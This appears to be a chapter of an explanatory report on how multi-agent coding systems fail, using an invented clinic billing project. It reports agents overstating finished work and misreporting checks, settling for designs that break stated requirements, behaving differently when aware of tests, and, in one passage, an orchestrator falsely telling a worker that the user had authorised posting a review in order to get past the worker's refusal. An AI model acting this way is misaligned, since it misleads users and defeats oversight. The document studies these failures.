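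Better monitors may not solve the timing problem either. In *Continue or Restart?*, Srinivasan, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether the early part of a run predicts its outcome, using 147,002 recorded runs. They compared successful and failed attempts at the same task, since a monitor can otherwise score well just by recognising hard tasks. After 20,000 tokens, their monitors picked the better of two attempts about half the time, no better than chance. In their main collection, 88% of the agents had already run a test by then. The monitors were simple statistical models and one small language model, so a stronger one might do better. But together with the restart experiments, this result suggests that an agent's chance of success can fall sharply early in a run with little sign of it in the text.

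Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart*, had more success with a trained monitor that stops a suspect run and starts a new one. Their setting allowed it to stop about a quarter of the runs that would have succeeded. Restarting from scratch barely changed the share of solved tasks, from 66.6% to 66.8%. When the new run could also see and reuse the abandoned run's edits, the share rose to 71.8%, so most of the gain came from reusing work rather than from stopping the run.

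### How far this applies to newer models

The models in *Failure as a Process* date from 2025 and passed between 19% and 45% of the tasks across models and scaffolds. Current models are far better. Vals AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* (2026) lists Claude Opus 5.5 at 87.6% and GPT-6 Astra at 87.3% in October. Both used a version of a scaffold with which the 2025 models had passed 29% to 43%. The two sets of tasks overlap but are not identical, so the size of the improvement is approximate.

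Failures remain common on harder work. Claude Fable 5 passed 84% of the tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.1 but only 34% in the later, more demanding version 3.0. The clinic's booking system is probably easier than most of the version 3.0 tasks, though larger than many in version 2.1. Neither score is much evidence of how an agent would handle a request that leaves out half the requirements.

The 2026 model that Shen and colleagues restarted also went wrong early, but it is well short of the frontier. For the strongest models, the evidence covers the kinds of failure, not their timing. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) tested agents on business workflows and classified about 97% of GPT-6 Astra's remaining failures, and 96% of Claude Opus 5's, as tool-use errors. Agents failed to recover when an action didn't work, and sometimes carried on as if it had, much like GPT-5 in the wrong folder. On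 terminal tasks, *Blind Spots* (2026) found that repeated steps, disobeyed instructions and weak checking were among the most frequent failures for every model tested.

Some contrary evidence suggests that stronger models may misuse information less and fail mainly where they lack ability. In *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index*, Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026) classified 6,028 failed runs of Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on hard tasks. The most common problems were wrong answers, faulty algorithms and damage to features that had worked before, which they attributed to gaps in understanding, knowledge and reasoning. But hard tasks are bound to expose a lack of ability, and these labels describe what was wrong with the result, which a false assumption could have caused. About a third of the hardest candidate tasks also turned out to be broken, so some failures on such tasks are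 not the agent's fault.

Coding agents still neglect stated requirements. *Eliciting and Mitigating Specification Satisficing in Coding Agents* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) describes agents that consider a design that meets a requirement, then settle for one that doesn't. In one task, DeepSeek V4 Flash had to write a function that repaired the faulty entries in a record and preserved the good ones. It first planned to do that, then chose a design that could overwrite good entries, which it called "arguably not 'preserving', but likely acceptable" in its reasoning. The finished code failed 2 of 69 tests.

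The agent made this choice before it wrote any code, so Wang and Zhang stepped in at that point. Asking GPT-5.6 Luna to review its plan for mistakes hardly helped, presumably because it had already accepted its own reasons. They then told the agent that the people who wrote the task might revise it, and asked where it had decided to handle a requirement differently. Once it answered, they said the requirements would not change and had it reconsider each choice. This raised the share of solved tasks from 44% to 50%. The clinic owner could probably use a list of these choices herself if it were in plain language, since she would know immediately that billing prepaid patients after each visit is unacceptable.

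## How errors pass between the orchestrator and its workers

Suppose each of the clinic's five workers does its part correctly 95% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. The chance that all five parts are right is 0.95⁵, or about 77%, so nearly one project in four would contain a faulty part. With ten parts, the chance that all are right falls to about 60%.

If each worker has a chance p of making an error and there are n parts, all the parts are right with probability (1 − p)^n. If the orchestrator checks the results, catches a share d of the errors and gets them fixed, the probability becomes (1 − p(1 − d))^n. Catching half of the errors would raise the clinic's 77% to 88%. On the same assumptions, *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) shows that without such a check, the whole job is at most n times as likely to fail as a single part. For the clinic, it is about 4.5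 times as likely (23% compared with 5%).

A single agent that built all five parts would also have five chances to go wrong, so the 77% comes from the size of the job, and these figures don't measure the harm done by delegating.

The assumption that errors are independent is doubtful too. The chance that everything is right could be from 75% to 95%, depending on how much the workers' errors overlap. A lot of overlap seems likely, since the workers often run on the same model and all get their briefs from the same orchestrator. If the orchestrator misunderstands how the clinic charges its patients, several workers may build on that misunderstanding. Their parts will then fit together, so no mismatch will reveal the mistake.

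Delegation does add handoffs, which the formula leaves out. The clinic's project has ten. If each handoff had an independent 98% chance (an invented figure) of preserving everything the recipient needed, all ten would succeed 82% of the time, and the chance of a correct project would drop from 77% to 63%.

In *Beyond the All-in-One Agent*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) simulated a company with 11 agents in six departments. Each agent could use only its own department's systems and had to pass on any other work. On office workflows with several stages, DeepSeek-V4-Pro completed 78% of the stages but only 50% of the whole tasks, and GPT-5.4 completed 42% of the stages and 5% of the tasks. Failures at individual stages would be enough to produce a gap like this, because a task succeeds only if every stage does. But strong models often performed more than 80% of their individual roles correctly,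 and Yu and colleagues concluded that the main difficulty was choosing the right agent, passing on context and coordinating the work.

### The kinds of delegation failure

Much of the research on these failures builds on MAST, a catalogue of 14 kinds of failure published in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025). The failures fall into three groups: poor system design, misalignment between agents, and failure to verify the result. According to *If You Want Coherence, Orchestrate a Team of Rivals* (Vijayaraghavan, Jayachandran and colleagues, 2026), Cemri and colleagues worked out the categories from 150 recorded runs with the help of expert annotators, and released more than 1,600 annotated runs from seven systems.

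A MAST label describes what a failure looked like but may reveal little about where it began. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026; not the SecureVibe team) had Claude trace 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems to their origins. The MAST label "incorrect verification" fitted 44 of the runs. Of these, 16 began with a wrong decision, 16 with an agent making something up, six with a corrupted handoff, four with a misread observation and two with a faulty brief. A reviewing agent approved bad work in all 44, but what it needed to check to notice the problem depended on how the fault began. After a corrupted handoff, for example, it might be checking a good answer to the wrong question.

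For the clinic, it is more useful to sort the failures by the direction in which information was travelling. The examples here are invented.

| Failure | Direction | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The brief leaves out something the worker needs | Down | The invoice worker never learns that children pay less |
| The orchestrator adds a wrong detail to the brief | Down | It asks for invoices in dollars, but the clinic charges in euros |
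| The orchestrator assigns work too early | Down | The booking worker starts before the database can store appointments |
| Two workers make different assumptions | Between workers | One saves times in local time, the other reads them as universal time, and bookings shift by an hour |
| The worker leaves a problem out of its result | Up | It couldn't reach the payment service, tested with a stand-in, and reported that payments work |
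| The orchestrator rejects a correct result | Up | It "corrects" a price that the worker had copied from the price list |
| The orchestrator sends a fault to the wrong worker | Down, during repairs | The login worker rewrites sound code because of a fault in the database |

### What goes wrong on the way down

In *Lost in Delegation*, Stojanovska, Kirsten and colleagues (2026) tested delegation by asking four models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, to find the release years of books, the ages of Nobel laureates, countries' growth rates and the launch years of products. The task should suit delegation because most questions covered several unrelated items, so an orchestrator could give each item to a different worker.

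In one set-up, a single agent searched the web. In the other two, an orchestrator without web access wrote requests for workers. The workers ran on the same model, searched the web and returned only their final answers. The orchestrator had to delegate every item in one of these set-ups and could answer some from memory in the other. Half of the datasets covered facts from before the models' training data ended, and half covered more recent facts.

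| Set-up | Correct on older facts | Correct on recent facts |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent without web search | 53% | 1% |
| Single agent with web search | 77% | 75% |
| Orchestrator that could delegate | 74% | 64% |
| Orchestrator that had to delegate | 77% | 66% |

On average, delegation made little difference on older facts but lowered scores on recent ones by about ten percentage points, even though the workers could together make up to twice as many searches as the single agent. The effect varied widely between models. On recent growth rates, GPT-5 scored 89% on its own, 43% with optional delegation and 35% with forced delegation. Qwen3-30B, the smallest model, did better with forced delegation in six of eight comparisons.

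Some errors began when orchestrators added wrong details to their requests. When GPT-5 was asked for the release year of *The Night We Met*, a 2026 novel by Abby Jimenez, it told its worker to find the year of the Lord Huron song of the same title. The worker answered 2015, which is correct for the song. For another 2026 novel, *The Calamity Club*, GPT-5 asked for the year of a film. The novel appeared three times in the worker's search results, but the worker still guessed 1913, and GPT-5 passed this on as the answer.

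The details an orchestrator adds to a question often help when the model knows the subject. When GPT-5 had to delegate and specified what kind of work a title was, it was right 93% of the time for older titles and 6% of the time for recent ones. Single agents also added wrong details to their searches, though less often. They could recover more easily because they saw the search results alongside the original question, whereas a worker had only the orchestrator's version.

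Stojanovska and colleagues doubt that telling the orchestrator to add nothing would solve the problem, because some additions lead a worker to the right item. For example, one orchestrator named the author of the novel *Sebring*, which helped the worker find the correct book.

These were web searches, and in coding, error messages would expose some of the wrong details. But the orchestrators' guesses were worst for recent facts, and the clinic's billing rules resemble those facts because no model can have learned them in training.

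Omissions do as much damage as additions. In Yu and colleagues' simulated company, agents often failed to delegate work they should have, sent too little context, or delegated before the groundwork was done. Some workers had to work on an article or a file that nobody had sent them. The agent that maintained the company's help articles had the lowest success rate of the operational roles, but it did considerably better when it received the task first than when it came later in the chain.

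The orchestrator can also misstate the whole request. In 10 of the 59 runs that Wang and colleagues examined from a system called CaptainAgent, the orchestrator gave its workers a garbled task description or a different task, so they worked on a question the user had not asked.

Even if every brief is accurate, each worker has to fill in what its brief leaves open, and it can't see how the others have filled in theirs. Vijayaraghavan and colleagues, who work at a company that builds multi-agent systems, give the example of one worker that assumes the financial year ends in December and another that assumes it ends in March. The orchestrator gets two sets of figures that don't match, with nothing to explain the difference.

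Letting workers talk to each other may not be enough to prevent this. Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026) describes CooperBench, a set of more than 650 programming tasks, each shared between two agents that could exchange messages. The best coding agents lost nearly half their capability when they worked in pairs, and the messages made almost no difference. In one exchange, an agent warned that a planned edit would cause a conflict, and its partner acknowledged the warning but made the edit anyway. However, the researchers chose tasks where conflicts were likely, and the pairs had no orchestrator to decide who would change what. The clinic's workers would probably make conflicting edits less often if the orchestrator divides the work sensibly.

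### What goes missing on the way up

Because workers send back only a short result, the orchestrator may get no record of what went wrong along the way. Stojanovska and colleagues observed the effect when a website blocked an agent from opening a page. Single agents still got 73% of the affected items right, compared with 54% for orchestrators that had to delegate and 52% for those that could choose whether to delegate. A single agent can tell which page failed and look elsewhere. In one delegated run, the orchestrator told a worker to use the World Bank's website. The worker couldn't open the page and didn't report the problem, and the orchestrator kept sending requests that ran into the same block.

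The comparison isn't perfect, because the agents didn't all meet refusals on the same items, and the delegated ones met more of them. The simplest remedy, telling workers to report every page they couldn't open, only partly worked. With this instruction, GPT-5's accuracy on recent growth rates rose from 43% to 51% with optional delegation and from 35% to 44% with forced delegation, still far below the 89% it reached alone. For GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI, the same instruction lowered accuracy by eight or nine points.

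An orchestrator may also fail to accept a correct result. In one case, a worker correctly reported that the novel *A Gathering of Shadows* came out in 2016, but the orchestrator misremembered the year as 2022 and concluded that the worker was wrong. The orchestrator openly challenged well under 1% of correct answers, but it assigned the same task again after 6% of correct answers on older facts and 9% on recent ones. Without the evidence behind an answer, the orchestrator had little basis for deciding whether to accept it.

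Wang and colleagues looked for evidence that agents had but did not use. In 68 of their 95 failed runs (72%), evidence contradicting the error appeared in the record before the run ended. In 60 of those 68 (88%), no agent acted on it. In 41 of those 60 runs, an agent had received the evidence and never mentioned it, and in the other 19 an agent acknowledged it and carried on. For example, one reviewing agent noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified.

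The 88% figure is the share of failed runs in which agents ignored contrary evidence. It does not apply to all runs, because those in which an agent noticed the evidence and corrected itself were more likely to succeed, and the sample excluded successes. In most of the failed runs, the system already contained the information that could have exposed the error, so the user did not have to supply it.

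The study has other limits. Claude annotated the runs from a written protocol, and Wang and colleagues did not have people annotate them again as a check. For 88 runs, they could compare the step where Claude marked the start of the error with the decisive step that human annotators had marked for an earlier study. The two were within one step of each other in 59% of cases, but they need not match, since an error can begin before it becomes decisive. The study's runs came from older systems, which mostly answered questions and involved no human users.

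A final answer may not come from an agent. Wang and colleagues searched the records of 58 failed runs of Magentic-One, a system with an orchestrator and several specialised workers. In 26 of them, the model provider's content filter had blocked a call by the orchestrator and ended its work. In 25 of these, the surrounding software then printed a "final answer" that no agent had written. The human annotators of the earlier study had blamed 21 of these failures on a worker, usually the one that browsed the web. Experts reading the full record can miss this, so the clinic owner has little chance of noticing it from a summary.

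### Why another attempt often repeats the error

Retrying a task that seems to have gone wrong works if the cause was a temporary tool fault, but it works much less well if the brief was misleading, because the worker starts again from the same text.

In *OrchestraBench*, Chen, Gu and colleagues (2026) planted faults of both kinds. They had Claude Sonnet 4.6 work through a chain of calculations, each using the previous result, and altered the instructions to imitate five of the failures in MAST. They checked whether the final number was right.

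| Planted fault | Correct final result |
|---|---|
| A tool fails | 100% |
| The instruction is ambiguous | 30% |
| Wrong information has got into the context | 0% |
| Two agents' results conflict | 0% |
| An agent acts before it should | 0% |

When the tool failed, Claude recognized the failure and did the calculation by hand. When the instruction was ambiguous, Claude sometimes guessed what was meant. Retrying may produce a different guess, but it gives the agent no better reason to choose it. The other three faults produced no error message, so the agent treated the wrong value as correct and used it in every later step. Automatic retries repeated these errors and only delayed their detection.

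The results were similar when Chen and colleagues presented the calculations as a loan application, though the success rate fell to 70% for tool failures and rose to 40% for ambiguous instructions. In a comparison of two models on ambiguous instructions, Claude Opus 4.8 recovered in 10% of cases, while Sonnet, the less capable model, recovered in 33%.

The three zeros need some caution because Chen and colleagues used a single agent to imitate a team, and built the chain so that a wrong value would spread unless the agent caught it. In a later, more informative variation, they gave the agent the correct earlier value and let it fix anything that looked wrong. It recovered from 67% of the faults other than tool failures, compared with 8% without that value. So the agent could repair many of the errors, but it needed something reliable to compare its work with.

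Real multi-agent systems have the same difficulty. In 29 of the 95 runs (31%) in Wang and colleagues' sample, an agent or a tool flagged that something had gone wrong. Agents responded to problems or doubts in 34 runs, usually by making a new plan or trying again. None of these responses fully removed the faulty information, and only four removed part of it. Typically, the new plan changed the next action but kept the false assumption, and the problem returned in another form. Going back to an earlier saved state would have fixed the problem in 35 runs. In 56, the fault was in the plan, the brief or a stopping rule, which the agents would have followed again after going back.

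Repairs can also break parts that worked. *Agent Mesh* (Shaikh, Bombarde and Pathak, 2026) analyses 147 incidents on a commercial platform where agents build and test software. In one, two components had caused a test to fail, but the orchestrating software reopened every component connected with the test. Five workers tried to repair their code, and three damaged code that had been correct. In another incident, the repair briefs pointed only to files that the workers were not allowed to change. The workers took 943 steps over 71 minutes, and spent almost half of those steps reading and searching for a cause that the platform had already found and discarded.

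Shaikh and colleagues built the platform and diagnosed its failures themselves, and they studied no other system. But their evidence comes from real software projects, and it shows a risk for the clinic owner. If she reports that an invoice is wrong, the orchestrator has to work out which part is at fault and delegate again. She can't tell whether it chose the right part or what else the worker changed.

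### When delegation is worth the handoffs

A single agent is not always better. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with several kinds of team on six sets of tasks, using models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. In one kind of team, the workers never communicated, and the system merely joined their answers. In another, a central orchestrator assigned the work, reviewed the results and could ask for another round.

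Kim and colleagues are often cited for the claim that independent agents amplify errors 17.2 times and centrally coordinated agents 4.4 times. These figures estimate, from the text of the agents' records, how much extra work coordination failures caused. Measured by failed tasks, the amplification was only about 1.1 to 1.3 times. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* compares the two larger figures with its own limit on failure rates, although they measure extra work. Kim and colleagues' main experiments had at most four agents, so that limit could not have exceeded four.

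The success rates give a clearer picture:

| Tasks | Single agent | Independent workers | Central orchestrator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | about 55% | 63% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 57% | 17% | 28% |
| Fixing bugs in real software (SWE-bench Verified) | 52% | 44% | 51% |
| Terminal tasks (Terminal-Bench) | 34% | 35% | 28% |
| Average over all six sets | 47% | 37% | 46% |

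The orchestrator helped a great deal with financial analysis, where workers could study regulation, company filings and operations separately before it combined their findings. It made results worse in Minecraft, where each step depended on the last. On average, central coordination roughly matched a single agent, while independent workers did worse. An orchestrator that reads and questions the results therefore seems better than one that only collects them.

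These experiments provide little support for delegating coding tasks. But they included only 20 coding tasks for each combination of model and team, so small differences mean little. They also gave single agents and teams the same total amount of text, about 4,800 tokens per attempt. Coding products usually give each worker its own context window, so the comparison may underestimate what teams can do on a large project.

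Two other findings support the argument that splitting the work can protect information. In Kim and colleagues' analysis, agents in centrally coordinated teams lost or left out earlier details in 8% of cases, compared with 16% to 25% for the single-agent baseline. The technology news site The Decoder reports that, in one experiment, structured teams did better than a single agent when the input text was badly corrupted, because dividing the work helped them separate relevant information from noise.

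Weaker models had more to gain from working in teams. Kim and colleagues found that extra agents rarely help once a single agent solves more than about 45% of the tasks. In the version published in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (2026), they call this a practical rule for choosing a design, not a universal law. The rule correctly predicted whether a team would help in 94% of the combinations they checked on the two sets of coding tasks.

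The best models now solve well over 80% of the tasks in a later version of Terminal-Bench, so by this rule they should need an orchestrator less and less for jobs of that size. The rule may not hold for a project too large for one context window. The clinic's booking system is between these in size, though its shared rules on prices and payments favour a single agent.

### One misread requirement in the clinic's software

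Suppose the owner mentions in her first message that some patients pay for ten sessions up front. She means that these patients should get no more bills until they have used all ten. The orchestrator interprets this as a per-visit discount for patients who commit to ten sessions, and puts "support ten-session packages" in the plan. The owner approves the plan because the phrase also fits what she meant.

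The example is invented, but the studies above contain a counterpart to each kind of failure in it. The misreading travels down in three briefs:

- The orchestrator asks the database worker to record whether each patient pays the standard price or the package price.
- It asks the invoice worker to charge package patients the lower price after every visit.
- It asks the test worker to confirm that package patients get the lower price.

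None of the three workers receives the owner's own sentence.

The database worker then imports the clinic's patient list, which has a column called "sessions left". A discount has no sessions to use up, so this column contradicts the brief. The worker has nowhere to put the numbers, so it saves them as notes. It truthfully tells the orchestrator that it has imported all the patients, but doesn't mention the column.

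The invoice worker follows its brief. The tests pass because they check the invoices against the same misreading. When the orchestrator combines the parts, it finds no conflict and reports that ten-session packages work and all tests have passed. The owner reads this as confirmation that the system won't bill her prepaid patients again. She tries a booking with an ordinary patient, and the invoice is correct.

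A few weeks later, a prepaid patient complains about a bill, and the owner tells the orchestrator that he should not have received one. The orchestrator sends the problem to the invoice worker, which adds a setting to stop invoices for individual patients and turns it on for him. His bills stop, so the repair seems to have worked. But the system still doesn't count sessions, so it keeps billing all the other prepaid patients. It also won't bill this man when he comes for an eleventh visit.

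The best time to catch the mistake would have been before any worker started. If the plan had stated that package patients would pay a reduced price after each visit, the owner would have seen at once that it was wrong. Wang and colleagues' results fit this fairly well. From reading the records of their failed runs, they judged that an agreed statement of the task and its limits, fixed at the start, could have caught the error in 67% of them. They judged that human review could have done so in 33%, but was never the most direct remedy. Nobody reran the systems with either safeguard in place. A reviewer who can't read code would presumably also catch fewer errors than one who can.

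The orchestrator could also have copied the owner's sentence into each brief beside its own interpretation. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, an agent repaired far more errors when it had a reliable value to compare with its work, and the owner's sentence could serve a similar purpose. A worker that had read "pay for ten sessions up front" would have been more likely to understand why the patient list has a column for sessions left.

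## How accurate the agents' reports of finished work are

The orchestrator told the clinic owner that ten-session packages worked and all tests had passed. This accurately described what the agents had built, but they had built the wrong thing. A report can also be wrong about the work itself, and the owner has little to go on besides the report and what she can see on the screen.

Later agents rely on reports too. If the owner asks for a waiting list next month, the agent that builds it will probably read the notes from earlier sessions. If the agent reads there that no patient can open another's invoices, it has little reason to check again. An orchestrator relies on its workers' reports in the same way within a single request.

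### How often a report contains an unfaithful claim

An unfaithful claim is a statement in a work report that the agent's own records contradict or do not support. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, looked for such claims in SWE-chat, a collection of real conversations between developers and coding agents that the developers agreed to make public. They drew 500 sessions at random, took one report from each where they could, and had 435 reports after removing unsuitable ones. One researcher compared the claims in each report with the preceding conversation and tool output, and a second verified the results.

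Of the 435 reports, 162 (37%) contained at least one unfaithful claim. Of these, 62 had one, 43 had two and 57 had three or more, so a report with one unfaithful claim usually had others. Most individual claims were still faithful. Yang and colleagues tested their automated detector on 2,356 claims, and the error rates they give for it imply that roughly one in five of those claims was unfaithful.

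Yang and colleagues counted a claim as unfaithful only if the records contradicted it or the agent asserted more than the records established. The lack of a test was not enough by itself. Some claims remained unresolved for lack of evidence, so the true share of affected reports could be higher than 37%. That figure describes this sample, and Yang and colleagues don't offer it as an estimate for all of SWE-chat or for other users. It also treats a wrong count of to-do items the same as a false claim that a repair is live.

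If each of the clinic's five workers independently had a 37% chance of sending back an unfaithful claim, the orchestrator would receive at least one about 90% of the time (1 − 0.63⁵). The real figure is probably lower because workers' results are usually shorter than full reports and cover smaller jobs. Yang and colleagues leave handoffs between agents to future research.

### What agents get wrong in their reports

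To find out what kinds of claims agents get wrong, Yang and colleagues turned to cases in which a user had challenged a claim and the agent had then admitted that it was inaccurate or unsupported. They were able to classify 339 claims:

| Category | Share of claims | What is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated task success | 69.3% | The work is less complete, or works in fewer situations, than the agent reports |
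| Misreported observations | 13.3% | The agent misstates a number, an action or the result of a check |
| Faulty technical explanations | 12.4% | The agent presents a guess about a cause as established, or gives an incorrect technical rule |
| Misattributed evidence | 8.3% | The agent credits real work or a real result to the wrong source, part or version |

The shares add up to slightly more than 100% because some claims belong to two categories.

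In one case of overstated success, an agent had to update a pull request, a set of proposed changes that awaits approval before joining a project. The agent merged the changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result and reported "Done". However, it had uploaded its work to the main copy of the project, while the pull request was linked to the contributor's own copy, so the change did not reach the pull request.

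Part of the promised work was missing or wrong in 110 of the claims. In another 71, the software did not behave as promised under some condition. For example, one agent raised the default limit on search results from 100 to 20,000 and told the user to search again to see all the serious findings, but the search page still requested only 100. In 56 claims, the agent treated a real edit or a limited check as proof that a feature worked. One agent tested a plugin with a stand-in for its host program and assured the user that it would start normally, but it hung on the user's next attempt.

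The "deployed and healthy" case is an example of misattributed evidence. An agent uploaded a repair and reported that the live service was running it without problems. The system had produced a healthy result, but it was for the previous version. Later checks showed that this version was still running and the new one hadn't started. If the clinic's agents made this mistake after repairing a fault that exposed patients' invoices, the owner would think the invoices were safe while strangers could still open them.

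An agent ran a tool that looks for errors in code and misreported the result as "All clean". It had filtered the output so that it saw only a line stating that the tool had checked 236 files and applied no fixes. That line can appear even when the tool has found errors, and a later check found a formatting error.

In one case, an audio program was silent, and an agent assigned to assess the problem suggested that one component might not be receiving any sound. The final report presented this as the established cause, although no test had isolated the component. The mistake is particularly relevant to orchestrated systems because one agent reported another's tentative finding as fact.

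Agents rarely seem to have invented the work altogether. Only 13 of the 339 claims misstated whether or when an action had happened, or what it had changed. Agents do sometimes fabricate evidence of success after a failed run, but in Yang and colleagues' cases they had usually done real work and overstated it. Overstated claims may be harder to spot than pure invention, because real edits and passing tests support them.

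### Why successful work can still have an unfaithful report

A report can be faithful even if the task failed, and unfaithful even if it succeeded. These are invented examples from the clinic:

| | Faithful report | Unfaithful report |
|---|---|---|
| **The work is good** | "One trial invoice was correct. I haven't tested refunds." Refunds also work. | "I have tested invoices and refunds." Both work, but the agent never tried a refund. |
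| **The work is faulty** | "I couldn't reach the payment service, so I don't know whether payments work." They don't. | "Payments work." The agent tested them only with a stand-in, and they fail with the real service. |

The unfaithful report in the first row could do harm even though refunds work. A later agent may see no need to test refunds before changing the invoice code, and the owner may trust the next report more because this one seemed to be right.

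An evaluation that measures only whether the software works can't distinguish between the reports in either row. Yang and colleagues therefore recommend scoring the report separately from the task. They also warn against a reporting score that only penalises false claims, because agents could score well by leaving out real achievements or hedging everything. They suggest comparing three reports on the same work, one overstated, one faithful and one with too many hedges. All three should get the same mark for the task, but only the faithful one should get full marks for reporting.

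### Who notices, and how much work it takes

After a user challenged an unfaithful claim, resolving the problem took an average of 4.3 further user turns and 12.7 minutes of recorded agent activity. The medians were three turns and 5.6 minutes, because a few long cases raised the averages. The slowest tenth of cases took more than 32 minutes. These times cover the agent's responses and commands but not the gaps before the user's next message, so they exclude most of the time users spent reading, thinking and typing.

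Users also expressed dissatisfaction in 40% of their messages while this was going on, compared with 18% in a sample from other sessions. Some of this dissatisfaction may have been about the broken software rather than the inaccurate report, since the study did not separate the two.

Several users noticed inaccurate reports by trying the software or because they knew roughly what to expect. In one case, an agent added four items to a to-do list of six and reported that the total had risen from 6 to 14. When the user asked how, the agent counted again and found ten. It then corrected the project's notes, which a later agent might have relied on. In another case, the agent reported that a change would make sure the database tables existed. The user restarted the server and got the same missing-table errors. When the user pointed this out, the agent discovered that its new code had discarded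 every instruction for creating the tables.

The clinic owner could have challenged some of these claims, because she would notice a wrong total or a program that hangs. She could have challenged the "deployed and healthy" report only if the fault was visible on the screen or she knew that the healthy result came from an older version.

The study classified only claims that a user had challenged and the agent had admitted were a problem, so the 69% share for overstated success describes claims that developers noticed. The mix may be different among unchallenged claims. Those that a non-expert user leaves unchallenged could include more claims about security or test results, but the study can't show whether they do. The 37% figure does not have this limitation, because Yang and colleagues sampled those reports without looking for complaints.

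A larger study suggests that agents seldom correct themselves without prompting. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined 20,574 sessions, including those in SWE-chat, for problems of any kind that led a developer to object or correct the agent. An AI model extracted and labelled 16,118 such episodes, and people checked samples of its work. Only 9% of the episodes had a visible resolution, partly because people are more likely to report a failure than to confirm a success. In 91% of the resolved episodes, the agent fixed the problem after the developer objected. In 3% the agent corrected itself, and in the rest the developer took over. These shares overstate how much depends on the user, because errors that the agent fixes before anyone objects are not counted as episodes.

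About 90% of the episodes wasted the developers' effort or reduced their trust but did not damage the code or any other system. Tang and colleagues caution against concluding that the agents are safe, because the developers were reviewing the work and could stop problems before they spread. Neither study tested non-expert users, but it seems reasonable to infer that people who can't test an agent's claims will challenge fewer false ones and accept more faulty work. The short correction times in Yang and colleagues' study would then offer little reassurance, because users would not start correcting faults they had not noticed.

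### Whether reports are becoming more accurate

Inaccurate self-reporting appeared in 22.6% of the episodes that Tang and colleagues studied. It was the third most common problem, after breaking an explicit instruction (38%) and misunderstanding what the developer wanted (27%). In one episode, a developer asked an agent to verify item by item that a task was complete and working. The agent said all ten parts were in place, but when the developer tried to add an IP address, the program failed because a database column was missing. The 22.6% is a share of the problems that developers raised, so it can't be compared directly with the 37% of sampled reports.

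From February 2025 to April 2026, the number of episodes per user message fell, but the share that involved inaccurate self-reporting rose. That share could have risen without reports becoming less accurate, if other problems, such as faulty code, declined faster. Command-line sessions also became more common over the period, and inaccurate self-reporting made up 27% of episodes in them, compared with 20% in code editors. Within each environment, the rise was not statistically significant. Tang and colleagues suggest that training may reward working code and apparent completion more than honest reporting, because honesty is harder to measure.

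Developers' own tests of newer models show some improvement. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of the same model with different safeguards, reports how often a classifier flagged training runs for final reports that contradicted what the model did. On a shared set of tasks, it flagged 0.59% of runs by Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.18% by Mythos 5.1. Claude models produced about 95% of the SWE-chat responses that Tang and colleagues labelled, in sessions from early 2026, so reports from the newest models may well be more faithful than those Yang and colleagues sampled.

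The 0.18% and the 37% measure very different things, because Anthropic designed its classifier to flag only clear-cut contradictions, while Yang and colleagues also counted claims that went beyond the evidence. Such a classifier could easily miss a claim like "deployed and healthy" that had a real health check behind it. The drop from 0.59% to 0.18% is therefore weak evidence of how far the more common overstatements have declined.

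Anthropic also ran an automated audit, in which one AI model puts another through simulated situations and a third scores the tested model's behaviour. Mythos 5.1 falsely claimed to have completed tasks less often than earlier models. It scored broadly the same as recent models on other measures of misleading users, including leaving out important facts and failing to disclose its own bad or lazy work. Both of these matter a great deal when the user sees only a summary. Anthropic lists work with other agents as a possible blind spot of the audit, because the model running the test plays the other agents.

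Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a LessWrong post, cheema (2026) cites figures that Anthropic published with a later model. An analysis of the model's internal activity linked awareness of being tested to a concrete choice in 35% of the audit transcripts for Mythos 5.1 and 43% for Mythos 5.2. cheema criticises Anthropic for giving little or no estimate of how this awareness changes the model's behaviour. Reports could be more honest in the audit than in normal use, but these percentages alone don't show that they are.

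OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also warns that a lack of observed failures in the company's own tests does not establish reliability across settings. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), testers found that the models released in November communicate more clearly than their predecessors. That should help the clinic owner understand a report, though a clear report can still be wrong.

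Agents can also misinform their workers. While monitoring its internal use of Fable 5.1, Anthropic found a case in which a worker had refused to post a code review without a direct order from the user. Fable 5.1 then started another worker with a message in the user's name, which claimed that the user had written the review and told the worker not to ask for confirmation again. The user had not written the review and had only typed "post". A permission check blocked the attempt. Anthropic found similar workarounds of safety checks in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs it monitored, but this kind of false claim is serious because the worker could not have recognised it from the message alone.

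### Checking a report against the agent's records

The agent's records already contain much of the evidence needed to expose an unfaithful claim, so a second AI system can check them before the user reads the report. Yang and colleagues built such a system, FaithDetector, which uses GPT-6 Astra. It receives the complete report and the relevant part of the records, and checks the report's verifiable claims against them. It uses the four categories to look for common problems, such as a test result from a different version. For each claim, it returns a verdict, the evidence and its reasons.

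They compared it with GPT-6 Astra working from a plain request to find any unfaithful claims in the report. Both had access to the same records:

| | FaithDetector | Plain request |
|---|---|---|
| Share of unfaithful claims found | 87% | 60% |
| Share of alarms that were correct | 91% | 79% |

Based on these rates, about 480 of the tested claims were unfaithful. FaithDetector missed roughly 60 of them, and the plain request missed about 195.

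One agent reported building a list with "infinite scroll", which loads more entries as the user moves down the page, but the code loaded them when the user pressed a button. FaithDetector caught the difference, and the plain request did not. In another case, FaithDetector raised a false alarm because an agent reported, without checking, that an installation had created a certain file. The human annotators had accepted the claim because the installation normally creates that file.

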